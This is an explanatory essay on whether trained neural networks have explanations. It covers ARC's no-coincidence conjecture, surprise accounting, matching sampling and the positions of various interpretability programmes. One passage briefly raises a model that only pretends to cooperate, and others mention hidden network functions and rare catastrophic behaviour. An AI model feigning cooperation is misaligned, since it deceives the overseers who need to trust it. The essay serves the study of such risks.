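The Alignment Research Center has tried to justify expecting trained networks to have explanations without relying on any method's track record. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 percent, mathematicians would assume that something explained it, even if they couldn't prove it. A trained network is similar because its loss is far lower than a random network's.

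The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, and no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is a property P, which a circuit C has if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

This would be astonishing in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number of exceptions to P is therefore

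2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ,

and the chance of having none is about e^(−2ⁿ). If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 exceptions. The chance of none is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some such structure, and that a short enough message can point it out. More exactly, there is a fast program V, the verifier, which reads a circuit and an advice string and either accepts or rejects them. (Fast means that its running time grows only as a polynomial in the circuit's size.) It must meet two conditions:

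- For every circuit with P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the second condition covered every circuit without P, instead of 99 percent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The weaker condition lets V accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no pattern. Whether an input that ends in n zeros is an exception then depends only on its middle n bits. On average, about one of their 2ⁿ settings gives exceptions, so such a circuit has P by luck about 37 percent of the time. V has to accept the circuits that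 do have P, so advice stating that the first n bits stay the same should be enough for V to accept, even though V will sometimes be wrong.

The choice of property also matters. The centre first considered the property of always outputting 1, but a verifier could test that by running the circuit on a few inputs, without any explanation. Exceptions to P, by contrast, are so rare in a random circuit that finding one by trial and error takes about 2ⁿ attempts.

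Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't imply that networks have clean abstractions. The advice can be longer than the circuit, provided its length is polynomial. The Alignment Research Center thinks a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size would probably be enough, but that still isn't short. It also acknowledges that some verifier might satisfy the conjecture using advice that doesn't naturally describe the circuit's structure. The conjecture is only that surprising behaviour always leaves evidence a program can check, which is a much weaker claim than that a small causal model exists.

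### The version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. For the argument about coincidences to work, such a network has to behave like a random function, so that its output on one input gives almost no information about its output on another. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that this requires the nonlinear activation function to average zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric around zero, meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it is never negative. In a deep ReLU network, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer, unless one subtracts a constant from ReLU to bring its average to zero.

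Their conjecture is about tanh networks with n inputs, each either −1 or 1, and n outputs, and it concerns the property that no input makes all n outputs negative. As before, it claims that there is a fast verifier that accepts every network with the property, given suitable advice, while 99 percent of random networks have no advice that it accepts. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

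This version seems flawed as written. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of making all the outputs negative, so we would expect only one exception instead of 2ⁿ. If the outputs are close enough to independent, about 37 percent of random networks have the property by luck. No verifier could accept an explanation for every one of those networks and also accept none for 99 percent of random networks. A small change to the property would fix this, which is to require that no input makes the first half of the outputs all negative. The expected number of exceptions would then be 2^(n/2), and random networks would almost never have the property by luck.

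Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the original conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, this would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they say, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. The second inference is too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property and a few strange families could make it false. Cryptographers already know how to disguise what a network does, as Dunbar and Aaronson mention. The important question for interpretability is whether gradient descent produces such networks when nobody is trying to hide anything, and we can't learn that from a theorem about all circuits.

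### Counting how much an explanation explains

Researchers also need a way to tell how good an explanation is. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring it in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that had to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. A good explanation makes the total small, so a longer explanation is better only if it lowers the second term by more than it raises the first.

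The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs go into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is OR instead of AND, and this reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits.

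| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates barely helps by itself, but together with the last pattern it explains everything. The bottom half has OR wherever the top half has AND, and the NOT gates make the bottom half always output the opposite of the top. For every input, one of the two halves therefore outputs TRUE. A researcher who stopped after the third row would have had a long explanation that was hardly better than a trivial one.

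Under surprise accounting, a table of a network's answers is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. The network that memorises random telephone numbers therefore has an explanation by this standard, but not a clean abstraction. If the explanation has to include the alignment map, the method could also expose the contrived maps that Sutter and colleagues constructed, because they would take a great many bits to describe.

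The centre prefers such explanations to proofs because a proof must account for every way parts of a network could interact. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, but shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Its estimates can be much closer to the truth, but new evidence can overturn them.

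### Explanations that only a program can use

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has worked towards a more practical standard, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. We could run it on many random inputs and count. The centre wants a program that reads the model's weights and an explanation of their structure, then estimates this at least as accurately in the same computing time without relying on random samples. The explanation's length can grow at most in proportion to the model's size.

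Knowing the structure can save an enormous amount of work. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸. Without knowing this, they would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see one catastrophe.

An explanation could meet the standard trivially by stating the answer. To prevent this, the centre divides the model's input into two parts and requires good estimates of the model's output for a random choice of the first part, averaged over the second. A single memorised number can't provide all of these estimates.

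Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for ordinary layered networks with random weights. Their program starts with a statistical summary of the inputs, including their averages and how they vary together, and works out how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network. More detailed summaries take longer to compute but usually give better estimates.

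For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the program were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The program was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples need, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 percent. That many samples would usually include no such events.

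These networks are an extreme case because all their weights are random. One with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights, and no short description captures them exactly. Yet a program can read the weights and predict the network's average output with far less computation than running the network would take. So a network can lack a short description and still be open to analysis. However, the result covers only averages and probabilities, while a user or an auditor usually wants to understand the answer to a particular question.

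Trained networks are a much harder problem, because training creates the kind of structure that this method assumes is absent. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect this to require a record of the training. They conjecture that reasoning about a network's mechanisms can match any method of estimation, given information about how the weights came about. They suggest testing the idea on the average behaviour of cellular automata, the kind of system behind Wolfram's grids. Success would show that even irreducible processes can have averages that we can work out without running the processes.

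### Concepts that people cannot learn

The Alignment Research Center's programme relies on an explanation existing in a weak sense, but people don't have to be able to understand it, because only a program has to use it. Most interpretability researchers would consider an explanation that nobody can understand a failure.

An explanation can be unintelligible because it is too long, even if each part is clear, as with the code of an operating system. People can deal with this by dividing up the work or asking a computer to find the relevant pages. An explanation can also be unintelligible because it uses what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. In that case, even a one-page explanation could be useless.

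According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts are not a serious obstacle. In the strong form of the principle, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in the weak form they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak form, but they don't argue that either form is true. They also don't define which intelligences count as suitable, and they ask other researchers to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it.

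They do suggest what a proof might look like, based on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way and can understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating something is not the same as understanding it. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and get the right output without learning anything about how it works. A proof of Explanatory Optimism would need to explain what understanding requires beyond simulation.

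The weak form may also be too weak for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean most of the variance in a network's behaviour. People could then understand 99 percent of what a model does while the remaining 1 percent contained the behaviour an auditor was looking for. The same problem with rare cases arises here, even if every concept in the 99 percent is familiar.

### What different research programmes need

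Researchers who disagree about whether networks have short explanations tend to choose different projects. Leo Gao, the first-named researcher on OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, argues for trying to understand networks completely. Gao compares this to using a debugger instead of guessing at a program's faults from what it prints. Complete understanding should help most when several hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be cooperating or only pretending to. Gao also expects such understanding to remain useful even if future systems are very different from current ones. Gao concedes that it may be impossible, but thinks the benefits would be large enough to justify trying.

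Neel Nanda led the study of the network that adds modulo 113, but his team has since given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems, as Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the problems it cares about. The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or training a linear probe, and developing new ones only when those fail. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

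The programmes depend on the expectation of clean abstractions to very different degrees.

| Programme | Does it need a short explanation of the network? | Do people need to understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully understanding ordinary networks | Yes, for most of their behaviour | Yes |
| Training sparse networks to be readable | Only of the sparse network | Yes |
| Pragmatic interpretability | No, a few useful variables are enough | Only enough to use them |
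| Matching sampling | No, it can be as long as the network | No |

Gao's bet could still succeed if ordinary networks turn out to be too tangled to understand, because researchers could train readable ones instead. Those networks would have to be capable enough to matter, and so far they are small and take a lot of compute to train. Understanding a small readable network might also reveal patterns that help researchers understand larger ones, which is part of Gao's plan.

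Nanda's approach could work almost regardless of whether complete abstractions exist. A probe for harmful requests can work in a network that is otherwise incomprehensible, so its success would be little evidence that the rest of the network has a clean abstraction. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects that when researchers judge interpretability by such tasks, they keep whatever beats methods that ignore the network's internals, whether or not it leads to understanding. This could be a serious problem if nobody has thought to design a task for the most dangerous behaviour.
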